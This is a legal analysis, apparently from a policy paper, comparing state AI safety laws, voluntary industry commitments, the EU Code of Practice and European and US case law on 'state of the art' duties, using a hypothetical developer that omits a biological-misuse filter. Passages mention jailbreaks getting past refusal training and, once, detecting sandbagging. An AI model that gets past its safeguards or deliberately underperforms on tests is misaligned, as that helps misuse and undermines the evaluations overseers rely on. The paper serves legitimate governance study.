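The closest thing to a match clause for American developers is in an earlier document without legal force, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies undertook to publish safety frameworks and affirmed their commitment to "implement current best practices related to frontier AI safety", which is a much stronger commitment than describing those practices.

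The commitments list examples of current best practice, including red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) and protecting unreleased weights from theft and from insiders. The list is open-ended, so a new safeguard could become best practice without an amendment. But the commitments designate no one to decide when that has happened, and companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. State legislatures later made the framework compulsory but omitted the promise to implement best practices.

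On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". SB 315 also relies mainly on an external auditor, but it sets by statute what the auditor can see and must report.

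### One developer without the filter

Suppose six companies count as large frontier developers in 2028. Five run a separate filter on biological questions and answers and agree that it is the best available safeguard. The sixth knows about the filter, decides it costs too much, and relies on refusal training instead. Its framework describes in detail a yearly review of other companies' safeguards, which it has carried out. It has also signed both voluntary documents.

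| Instrument | Position of the sixth developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Has to explain itself, in general terms | It must describe its approach to best practices, but need not say why it rejected this filter |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Has to explain itself, in more detail | The description must be detailed, but the developer may still reject the filter |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Has to explain itself and undergo an audit | The auditor checks whether the yearly review took place |
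| SB 813 (California) | Faces nothing | It need not hire an IVO, and any audit it does commission is only evidence if someone sues |
| AB 1405 (California) | Faces nothing | The duties fall on auditors |
| Seoul commitments | Has arguably broken a promise | The filter looks like a "current best practice", but there is no penalty |
| White House accord | Faces nothing in law | No court can enforce the accord |

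Under the EU Code, by contrast, the AI Office could at least ask this developer to justify the older safeguard.

Small changes to the facts would put the sixth developer in breach of the state laws. If its framework did not mention best practices, the framework itself would not comply. If the framework promised to adopt whatever the industry agrees is best, the developer would break that promise, and therefore the law, by not having the filter. New York and Illinois also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the sixth developer could not tell the public that its biological safeguards were in line with its competitors' unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

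A developer that had once promised the filter could remove the promise, but if the change was material, the New York and Illinois acts would require it to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The acts require no such justification from a developer that never promised the filter, so they put more pressure on a company that lowers its own standard than on one that started with a low standard. This gives companies another reason to promise little at the outset.

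Neither act lets private individuals sue over a violation. But both leave duties under other laws intact, so someone harmed by the model could still sue for negligence and cite what the other five companies did.

### What an auditor can check

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Large developers must have one every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

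The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that contains the framework duties. Part of this is checking that the framework covers all ten required topics, which anyone can do. The auditor can also compare the framework with what happened inside the company. For the sixth developer, that means asking for the minutes of the yearly review, the list of safeguards reviewed, and the name of whoever decided against the filter. If the staff cannot produce any record, the auditor should report a deviation.

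The section also includes the ban on misleading statements, and the auditor has access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. An auditor could therefore find that the developer called refusal training "highly effective" in a transparency report when its own tests showed that 40 in 100 attacks got through. This is probably the most valuable check under a disclosure law, because outsiders cannot make it themselves.

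How much an auditor can find depends heavily on how the developer wrote its framework. If the developer states that its safeguards will stop at least 95 in 100 attacks in its standard test, the auditor can look at the test results and report a failure. If the developer instead promises "mitigations proportionate to the risk", almost any safeguard is consistent with that promise. If it promises to follow industry consensus, the auditor first has to find out whether a consensus exists, and the act does not define the phrase.

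The act's reference to "best practices" in auditing doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns how the auditor works, such as how much evidence to collect. It does not authorise the auditor to mark a developer down for lacking a filter that every other developer has. The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, and the act does not stop an auditor from adding a remark about the filter. But the report's required recommendations concern only how the developer could better ensure compliance with the act, and a developer that has complied can ignore the remark.

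Publicity from the audit may still put some pressure on the sixth developer. A developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Researchers who compare the six reports might notice that five describe checks on a filter and one does not, unless the companies have redacted those passages as trade secrets or for security reasons.

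## How high the standard sits: European courts

The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so courts have had little chance to interpret the Code's references to the state of the art. But European judges have spent decades interpreting similar phrases in other laws. Much of that case law concerns whether such a phrase requires a firm to match its competitors, the best equipment anyone can build, or the latest research.

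### The three levels in *Kalkar*

The best-known scale comes from the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a decision about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor. In 1972 the authorities granted the first construction permit for the reactor, and the owner of a farm within a mile sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every precaution necessary under existing scientific knowledge and technology. The appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and asked the Constitutional Court whether the act was valid.

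In its answer, the Constitutional Court described three formulas that a legislature can use to keep safety law up to date.

Under "generally recognised rules of technology", officials only have to find out what most practising engineers think. The court pointed out that this standard lags behind the technology because engineers need time to try a method and agree on it.

The "state of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) standard avoids the delay because a method can qualify without being generally recognized or confirmed in practice. But this makes it harder for courts and agencies to establish the facts. According to the full German text of the decision, they must engage with engineers' disagreements to work out what is technically necessary, suitable and avoidable.

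The Atomic Energy Act used the most demanding formula, the "state of science and technology". According to the full text, the operator must take whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. If those precautions are not yet technically possible, the authority must refuse the permit.

| Formula | Whose opinion counts | How fast it moves | What the regulator must establish |
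|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Most practising engineers | Slowly, after a method has proved itself | That a majority accepts the method |
| State of the art | Leading engineers, even if most of the field has not followed them | With the best available technology | That the method is technically suitable and necessary, despite disagreement |
| State of science and technology | Researchers, including those with a defensible minority view | With published findings, even ahead of what anyone can build | That current science considers the precaution necessary |

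Suppose that in January researchers show that refusal training cannot stop a certain kind of biological misuse, and sketch a filter that might. In June one developer gets such a filter working on all its traffic. By the following June most engineers in the field accept it. Under the recognised rules, a developer could wait until the second June. Under the state of the art, it would need the filter, or something as good, from about the first June. Under the state of science and technology, it could not release a dangerous model from January, even though no working filter existed yet. This last standard can therefore stop an activity, whereas the other two mostly affect how firms carry it out.

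The highest standard, the "state of science and technology", is also difficult to apply. In 2001, when the Atomic Energy Act was more than forty years old, the German environment ministry commissioned an expert opinion on nuclear precaution that combined engineering and law. The legal half, by Roller (2002), assessed what precaution against damage the standard required.

German courts have left most such questions to the licensing authority. *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a court filing published by IPPNW, a physicians' group that opposes nuclear power, quotes a summary of the leading case, a 1985 ruling on the planned Wyhl reactor. The Federal Administrative Court held that judges should not replace the authority's assessment of scientific disputes with their own. It also expected the authority to consider all defensible scientific views, not only the prevailing one. A court can therefore overturn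 a permit because officials ignored a serious study, but it will rarely do so because it finds the study more convincing than they did.

### Why the court accepted open-ended terms

The constitutional objection was that parliament must make essential decisions itself and write laws precisely enough for people to know what they mean. The German Constitutional Court replied that parliament had made the essential decision by permitting nuclear power in a statute, and that the act covered the fundamentals of licensing. The court also reasoned that how precise a law must be depends on its subject. Agencies and courts had long interpreted undefined terms such as "reliability", and they could do the same here.

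The court also thought that open wording protected people better, and called it a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". In its view, a fixed safety standard, if parliament could write one at all, would hold back technical development and leave the public with outdated protection. The court reasoned that the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures as knowledge changed, and that some legal uncertainty was tolerable when the alternatives were impractical rules or no rules.

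The judges acknowledged that using an undefined term has a drawback, because the legislature leaves officials and, if someone sues, judges to define it. They also accepted that even the strictest formula leaves some risk, because nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still where the harm would be more serious. If dangers that seemed remote became more probable, the legislature would have a duty to act again.

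The argument about speed applies to AI at least as strongly as to reactors, but the argument about expertise is weaker for AI. A nuclear authority examines a design before anyone builds it and can refuse the permit, whereas a signatory to the Code makes the initial judgement itself and the AI Office checks it. The Code's chairs have also complained about the AI Office's staffing, which makes it hard to call the executive "better equipped".

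*Kalkar* also concerned a permit rather than a penalty, so a company facing a fine could argue that the law must describe punishable conduct more clearly than a "state of the art" clause does. The argument would probably have limited success, since European courts generally accept that professional firms may need expert advice to know what the law requires. It would be strongest where experts disagreed about which method was the state of the art and the AI Office had published no guidance.

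### How the Code's terms fit the German scale

The Code's best practice, defined as whatever providers accept as best, most resembles the recognised rules of technology, since both depend on agreement. But the German formula refers to practising engineers generally, including those who work for inspectors and customers, while the Code counts only providers of systemic-risk models. If all six providers believed that a weak test was adequate and most outside researchers disagreed, the test would still be best practice. The Code also doesn't require a method to have proved effective in use, so providers could agree on a new method sooner than engineers could under the German formula.

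The Code's definition of "state of the art" is broader than the German one. The German term covers only technology, while the Code's also includes the forefront of research and governance. Neither requires general recognition. The Code's standard is therefore close to "the state of science and technology". A published method for detecting sandbagging could be state of the art under the Code before any company had built it into its testing.

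However, the Code lacks the harshest feature of the top German formula, under which a nuclear operator would get no permit if science showed that a safeguard was necessary and nobody could build it. In that situation, a signatory to the Code would have to assess whether the remaining risk was acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. The Code also places "more innovative" methods above the state of the art, but it only permits providers to use them, while the top German formula imposes the heaviest duty on the scale.

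The German formulas determine how current a firm's methods have to be. "Appropriate", the Code's word for mitigations, cannot be placed on that scale because it concerns whether a measure suits its purpose. The closest comparison is data-protection law, which also requires "appropriate" measures.

The German version of Article 55 of the AI Act uses *Stand der Technik*, which will remind German lawyers of *Kalkar*. The European Court of Justice could find the German scale helpful but does not have to follow it, because EU terms have their own meaning, which the Court decides for every member state.

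### What a producer has to know

The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for injuries from defective products even if the producers were not careless. A producer can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was put into circulation. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. How much it protects producers depends on whose knowledge counts.

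The United Kingdom worded the defence differently in its own law, requiring the producer to show that a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that a company could meet this test by taking its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability into liability for negligence.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), the European Court of Justice interpreted the directive strictly. The defence depends on all scientific and technical knowledge, "including the most advanced level", rather than on the practices and safety standards of the producer's industry, and the law presumes that the producer was informed of that knowledge. A company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that none of its competitors had noticed the problem.

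The judges added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, and left national courts to decide what counted as accessible. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had given the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. He thought it would be unfair to expect a European producer to know of that study. He also thought that the most advanced knowledge could include a minority opinion, because a risk becomes foreseeable once a serious researcher has identified it.

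By this reasoning, an AI developer could hardly plead ignorance of a weakness described in a freely available research paper, even if only one small group had found it. An unpublished finding in a competitor's laboratory would presumably be inaccessible. So what developers are legally expected to know depends partly on how much they publish.

The European Court of Justice agreed with the Commission about how high the standard was, but the United Kingdom won the case. The British act put the burden of proof on the producer, did not limit the scientific knowledge that a court could consider, and instructed courts to interpret the act in line with the directive. The Commission could not point to any British judgment that had applied the act wrongly. BIICL's *Commission v UK*, a case summary from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, notes that the Commission would have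 been wiser to wait for one. The Court also stressed that the Commission had to prove the infringement and could not rely on presumptions. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may face the same difficulty if it relies only on the wording of a provider's framework to accuse the provider of using outdated tests.

National courts have applied the defence strictly. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2024), treats it as settled that the standard is the highest level of science and technology that existed when the product went into circulation, regardless of what a technician in the producer's position had to know or whether the particular producer had access to the latest science.

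The directive also let member states remove the defence and hold producers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available (European Commission, 2000). Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products.

### What a producer has to build

The leading German decision on what a company must do about a danger it knows about is *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), from the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. In April 2003 two side airbags went off in a moving BMW. The driver said that he had hit a pothole or swerved onto an unpaved verge, and that the airbags injured his carotid artery and caused a stroke.

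The appeal court had found no design defect. An expert had suggested ultrasonic sensors around the car, which would confirm contact with an object before the airbags fired. The court considered them elaborate, expensive and not state of the art, and held that a manufacturer need not take every technically possible precaution.

The Bundesgerichtshof found this reasoning contradictory. The court required reasonable precautions that were possible under the latest state of science and technology. If the sensors were technically possible, they could not lie beyond that state. The judges suspected that the appeal court had confused the state of science and technology with industry custom. They explained that the precautions firms actually take may lag behind technical development and therefore behind what the law requires.

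The courts also set an upper limit on the standard. A manufacturer has to adopt a safer design only when experts have reliable knowledge that it works and, as a rule, when it is ready for series production. It does not have to adopt designs that exist only on paper or that engineers are still testing.

The Bundesgerichtshof used almost the same words as the Atomic Energy Act, but its airbag standard is lower in practice and closer to the state of the art in *Kalkar*. A nuclear operator may have to wait for a precaution that nobody can yet build, whereas a carmaker only has to use what is ready. If no available design removes a danger, the court must weigh the product's risks against its benefits and decide whether the manufacturer should sell it at all. This resembles the Code's test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, except that a judge makes the decision.

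In the earlier example of three safeguards against biological misuse, a court applying the airbag judgment would not accept refusal training merely because every provider used it. It would probably treat the separate filter, which two providers ran successfully, as ready for series production. It would not blame a competitor for lacking the monitor of the model's internal activity, which was still experimental.

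The airbag formula has spread beyond Germany. *Haftung des Autoherstellers für eine „brandgefährliche“ Standheizung* (Spitzer, 2010), an Austrian case note on a car heater that posed a fire risk, reports the rule in nearly identical terms, including the warning that industry custom may lag behind.

The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back without holding BMW liable, because the appeal court had not established whether the sensors were feasible and affordable, or whether BMW should have sold the car without them. It also criticised the appeal court's treatment of warnings. Even if a manufacturer cannot reasonably design a danger away, it may have to warn users about it, and a serious suspicion of harm to health is enough to trigger that duty.

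BMW had argued that it did not know about the problem in time. A government research report on 692 accidents with suspected airbag faults reached it only in August 2000, after the car was on the road. But in 1999 BMW had recalled earlier models in Mexico and the United States because their side airbags misfired, and it believed that new software had solved the problem. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the appeal court was wrong to excuse BMW on the ground that it did not know this car's airbags could misfire.

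In *Heißwasser-Untertischgerät* (2013), a case about an under-sink water heater that exploded, the same court stated that the development-risk defence depends on whether anyone could have recognised the general danger of the chosen design. A producer cannot rely on the defence merely because nobody could have found the specific fault that caused the accident. For the same reason, the defence is unavailable for manufacturing faults of a known kind. In a German case summarised by BIICL, in which a cracked bottle had got through quality control, the court treated that limit as uncontroversial.

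An AI developer would have trouble using the defence after someone got past its safeguards with a new jailbreak, because the general danger that users will find new jailbreaks is well known, even if nobody had seen that particular prompt before. Losing the defence does not by itself make the developer liable, because the injured person still has to show that the product was defective. In the water-heater case, the judges said that a merely theoretical possibility of injury is not a defect.

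Taken together, the product-liability cases require a producer to know the most advanced accessible science, but to build only what is ready and reasonable. The Code similarly requires state-of-the-art methods for assessing risk and "appropriate" measures for reducing it. The distinction is easy to defend, since a company can read a new paper in an afternoon but may need months to turn it into a reliable safeguard. It does not justify leaving a proven safeguard unused, which would often be a defect under the airbag judgment.

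### When security fails despite precautions

Data-protection law also deals with safeguards that were reasonable and still failed. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, implementation costs, the nature of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 24 requires the organisation in charge (the controller) to take appropriate measures and be able to demonstrate that its processing complies.

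In 2019 attackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency, and data on more than six million people appeared online. One of them, identified as VB, claimed about €510 for her fear that her data would be misused. A Sofia court dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. Her appeal led to the European Court of Justice's ruling in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21) in December 2023.

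The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage the risk of a breach and does not assume that they can eliminate it. If every breach proved a violation, a controller that suffered one could never show that its measures had been appropriate, and the duty to demonstrate compliance would make no sense.

The controller, not the victim, has to prove that the measures were appropriate. A national court must identify the risks the processing created and then examine whether the measures, and the way the controller applied them, matched those risks. Controllers have some discretion in choosing measures, but a court cannot simply accept their account of what they intended to do. It also cannot treat an expert report as always necessary or always sufficient. A controller is not exempt from paying compensation merely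 because criminals caused the damage. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

The burden of proof matters a great deal when only the company knows how its safeguards work. Someone injured with the help of an AI model could not inspect the developer's filter, just as VB could not inspect the agency's servers. If victims had to prove that a filter was outdated, many claims would fail under any legal standard. C-340/21 shows that a moderate standard can be quite effective when the defendant has to justify its safeguards.

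The ruling applies directly only to personal data, and its reasoning depends on the GDPR's accountability rules. The AI Act suggests a similar approach, since a provider outside the Code has to demonstrate adequate means of compliance. But to fine a provider, the AI Office would presumably have to prove the violation, as the Commission had to in C-300/95.

### Which date counts

A moving standard has to be applied as of a particular date, because hindsight makes old safeguards look worse. Product liability law has traditionally used the date when the producer put the product into circulation. In the airbag case that was before March 2000, so a sensor that became ready for production in 2002 could not show that the design had been defective. Later discoveries could still matter, because German law also requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and respond to new dangers.

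Under nuclear and data-protection law, the standard continues to apply after operation begins. In *Kalkar*, the court expected the authorities to assess and adjust safety measures constantly. Under the GDPR, controllers must review and update their measures where necessary, so a system that was secure at launch can become inadequate even if it has not changed.

An AI model that runs on the developer's own servers is easier to treat like a data system than like a car. The developer can add a better filter in one place and every user will have it, whereas someone who has downloaded the model's weights may never install an update. It would make sense to require continuing improvements from a developer that keeps control of its model, and to judge one that publishes the weights mainly by what it knew and did before release. A developer that publishes the weights should then have to be more cautious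 at the outset, because it gives up its chance to correct a mistake.

### When cost is an excuse

Cost has almost no role in the development-risk defence as C-300/95 describes it. The defence depends on what people could know, even if discovering the defect would have been expensive. Cost also matters little under the nuclear formula, because a standard that can require precautions nobody has yet managed to build allows few objections to their price.

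The airbag judgment requires manufacturers to take reasonable precautions. To decide whether a precaution is reasonable, a court considers production costs, consumer habits, the sales prospects of the changed product, and the relation between costs and benefits. The greater the danger, the more a manufacturer has to spend, and threats to life and health justify more spending than threats to property. For example, a developer would struggle to justify omitting a filter that adds 2% to the cost of answering questions if it prevented help with biological weapons, but might reasonably omit it if it only prevented occasional rude answers.

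The GDPR lists implementation costs beside the state of the art, so a small charity can have simpler security than a bank, but cost does not excuse security that is inadequate for the risk. The Code's definition of "appropriate" does not mention cost. A provider could still raise the issue of cost by arguing that an expensive measure was not "necessary", or by citing the AI Act's requirement that codes of practice contain proportionate measures.

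### What a technical standard proves

In *Heißwasser-Untertischgerät*, the Bundesgerichtshof rejected a version of an argument companies often hope to rely on, that following a recognised technical standard is enough. The heater in the case carried a German "tested safety" mark, and an inspection body had later found the individual device free of defects. The court said that the failure of both examinations to detect the danger did not show that nobody could have recognised it with the knowledge available at the time.

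The importer nevertheless won that appeal, because the lower court had decided without consulting experts that a water sensor or pressure valve would have made the heater safe. The lower court thought any layperson could imagine this, but the Bundesgerichtshof held that it was a question for experts. The ruling matters to regulators too, because it means that a court that rejects a technical standard needs evidence of what would have been better.

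German judges treat voluntary standards similarly in other cases. In a 1998 case on soundproofing, the Bundesgerichtshof described the standards of DIN, Germany's standards institute, as private recommendations that may reflect the recognised rules of technology or fall behind them. A committee can take years to revise a standard, so it can lag behind even these rules, which are the lowest level in *Kalkar*.

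Complying with a standard has a stronger legal effect when a law provides for it. Under the 1985 directive, a producer is not liable for a defect caused by complying with mandatory rules, since it had no lawful alternative. Voluntary standards do not give this defence, and presumably the Code would not either, because nobody has to sign it. Under the GDPR, following an approved code of conduct is one element in showing compliance. Following an EU harmonised standard has a stronger effect, because it creates a presumption of conformity. The authorities can rebut that presumption, but until they do, a company can generally rely on the standard even if research has moved on. A harmonised standard for AI models could therefore make the rules clearer but slower to reflect new research.

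### The wording of other EU laws

Several other EU laws use similar phrases but differ in how strict a standard they set. The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. The Medical Device Regulation applies to products from bandages to diagnostic software. The 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

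| Law | Reference to current knowledge | Nearest German level | Does the clause mention cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Takes the "state of the art" into account | State of the art, as one factor among several | Yes |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 21 | Takes the "state-of-the-art" into account, and relevant European and international standards where applicable | State of the art, as one factor among several | Yes |
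| Medical Device Regulation, Annex I | Takes the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account | Generally recognised rules of technology | No |
| Product Liability Directive of 2024, Article 11 | "Objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" | State of science and technology, for discovering defects | No |

The medical wording is the easiest to misread. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, explains that the state of the art is what people currently and generally accept as good practice, not necessarily the most advanced solution. The Code's meaning is nearly the opposite, because it requires the state of the art to go beyond best practice. A company that makes both medical software and a general-purpose model could therefore use a method that counts as state of the art for the software but not for the model. Article 8 of the AI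 Act, on high-risk systems, uses the medical wording.

The 2024 directive keeps the development-risk defence and the high level of knowledge from C-300/95, but it changes the date at which that knowledge is assessed. A manufacturer that still controls its product after release, for instance because it can supply software updates, must also show that nobody could have discovered the defect while it had that control. It also cannot escape liability for a defect that arose because it failed to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that keeps updating an AI system can therefore be held to knowledge that emerges long after release.

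The directive limits this effect by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one, or a better version of the same one, is already on the market or arrives later. An injured person can cite a competitor's filter that stops more attacks as evidence that a safer design was possible, but must still show that the system that harmed them was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

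## Whether industry custom settles the matter: negligence and product liability

A developer accused of using weak safeguards will often answer that everyone else in the industry does the same. European judges have given that answer little weight in product-liability cases. American and English courts have also considered it in negligence cases, where someone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care must compensate the victim. Negligence law applies to AI developers even where no AI statute does. "Reasonable care" is a moving standard, because precautions become cheaper and people learn more about dangers.

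### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* headed north from Virginia, each towing three barges full of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale hit them off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank after the tugs had rescued their crews.

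Four other tugs with similar tows had left Virginia the same afternoon and had gone into the breakwater on 8 March. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), heard evidence from three of their masters, who had all received weather forecasts by radio. He concluded that none of these tugs would have stopped without the forecasts. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but these were the masters' personal property and barely worked. Both masters admitted that they would probably have sheltered if they had heard the forecasts.

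No statute required tugs of this kind to carry a radio receiver, but Coxe held the owner responsible because receivers had become so common. One master testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had them, and Coxe described their use as almost universal. On these findings, the owner had fallen below the custom of its trade.

The owner appealed and lost again, but for a different reason. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932), writing for the federal appeals court in New York, found no general custom, because only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios and the others left it to their crews. Hand counted the owners who supplied radios, whereas Coxe had counted the tugs that carried them.

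Hand then considered whether the lack of a custom excused the owner. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In his view, courts must have the final say, and some precautions are so important that a firm cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else does too. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and the only way for a tug at sea to learn of distant weather.

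Hand did not need so broad a statement to decide the case. He pointed out that some tugs had radios and some did not, and that in such a situation a court could say the careful owners were right and the others too slack. A claimant against an AI developer would therefore have a stronger claim if even one competitor already used the missing safeguard. If none did, the claimant would have to rely on the broader statement.

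American courts have repeated that statement for decades. In 2002 a federal appeals court cited Hand for the rule that custom is only some evidence of what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be negligent. In 1996 another court was more cautious, saying that judges should not find, without good reason, that a whole trade has lagged.

### Working out whether a precaution is worth its cost

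The tug judgment gave no general method for deciding which precautions a firm must take when its competitors do not. Hand suggested one fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after two men from a tug adjusted her lines badly. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant had left 21 hours before she broke loose. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for its own loss.

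Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L.

Learned Hand put no figures into his formula. He thought it fair to expect an attendant aboard during working hours, because tugs were constantly moving barges in the crowded wartime harbour, and the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. But he left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night and suggested that custom should decide that question if a custom existed, perhaps because he was reluctant to put a value on a worker's evenings ashore. So even Hand thought custom could sometimes settle the matter.

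The formula can require a safeguard that no competitor uses. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer relies on refusal training, as all its competitors do, but could add the filter from the earlier example, which reduces successful attacks from 40 in 100 to 4 in 100. The filter costs $20 million a year, including the business lost when it blocks harmless questions. A biological attack aided by the model would cause $50 billion of harm, and the filter makes such an attack 90% less likely.

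If the chance of an attack without the filter is 1 in 1,000 a year, the filter reduces it to 1 in 10,000. The reduction is 9 in 10,000, and multiplying that by $50 billion gives $45 million a year. This is more than the filter costs, so the developer is negligent if it leaves the filter out.

| Precaution | Yearly chance of attack without it | Yearly chance with it | Expected loss avoided per year | Cost per year | Must the developer take it? |
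|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, if the risk is high | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $45 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Filter, if the risk is low | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 | $4.5 million | $20 million | No |
| Replacing the filter with the monitor, if the risk is high | 1 in 10,000 | 0.75 in 10,000 | $1.25 million | $30 million extra | No |

The monitor of the model's internal activity fails the test because blocking more harmless questions costs far more than its small gain in safety is worth. The first two rows are more troubling because they differ only in the estimate of the risk. The filter is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least 4 in 10,000, and nobody has the data to say whether it does. Tug owners knew roughly how often March gales occurred, but two competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the risk of a rare catastrophe,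 and the result of the case would depend on which of them the jury believed.

This uncertainty makes custom attractive as a substitute, since a court can at least observe what other firms do. But the other firms have no better data about the risk, and they save $20 million a year by assuming it is low.

A claimant must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. In 1932, the tug masters' own testimony largely proved this. With the figures above, the filter would stop nine in ten of the attacks that get past refusal training, so a court could conclude that it would probably have stopped this one. A claimant who argued that the developer should have chosen the monitor instead of the filter would find this harder to prove. Even if the monitor caught everything the filter caught, it would stop only one in four of the attacks that get past the filter, and courts normally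 require a probability above one half.

### Where custom did govern: medicine

English law has given doctors much more protection than Hand gave tug owners. In 1954 John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about using relaxants, which had their own dangers. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors take the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

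*Bolam* differs most from *The T.J. Hooper* when practice is divided. Hand could fault most tug owners because a few were more careful. Under *Bolam*, a doctor in the less careful group is not negligent as long as that group is a responsible body of doctors.

The House of Lords limited the rule forty years later in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority*, where Browne-Wilkinson (1997) gave the leading opinion. A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage in hospital after his breathing failed and his heart stopped. Nurses had called a doctor, who did not come. She said she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable.

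The Lords held that a court can find a doctor negligent despite supporting expert opinion. The passage quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* permits this when the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible". The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion with a logical basis. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and they did not reject it in this case. Timms' *Clinical Negligence*, a law firm's summary, notes that the defence won at trial, in the Court of Appeal and in the House of Lords.

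English courts also apply *Bolam* to other skilled professions, so an AI developer might try to rely on it. In the earlier example, five of six developers use the filter and the sixth relies on refusal training. Under *Bolam* alone, the sixth would need some respectable experts who considered refusal training adequate. After *Bolitho*, those experts would also have to justify letting 40 in 100 attacks succeed when a better safeguard is available. They might succeed if the filter had a serious drawback, such as blocking urgent medical questions. It would be much harder if the developer had only wanted to save money, and that decision hardly involves the professional skill that *Bolam* covers.

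American courts have mostly judged doctors by professional custom too. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington State. Barbara Helling had consulted two eye specialists for years before one of them measured her eye pressure and found glaucoma. She was 32 and had lost most of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease.

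The jury had found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court reversed and held them negligent as a matter of law, leaving only the amount of compensation to be tried. Hunter quoted Hand's passage about a lagging industry and stressed that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

He did not calculate whether testing everyone was worth the cost. If blindness is valued at a loss of $1 million (an invented figure), a 1-in-25,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $40 per patient. A cheap test could cost less than that, but the total must also include the cost of false alarms. Justice Utter noted in a separate opinion that a high reading leads to further tests.

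Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call doctors careless when they had taken all the usual precautions. In his view, the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, which does not depend on fault, because the patient should not have to bear a loss that a simple test could have prevented.

Few courts in other states followed the decision, and Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that tied malpractice to the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. The state's Supreme Court held in 1979 that *Helling* had survived, because legislators had replaced "practiced" in the bill with "possessed", and doctors may possess skills they do not routinely use. The choice between those words would also matter in an AI statute, because a developer may have a working filter that it has not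 switched on.

### Should courts defer to AI developers?

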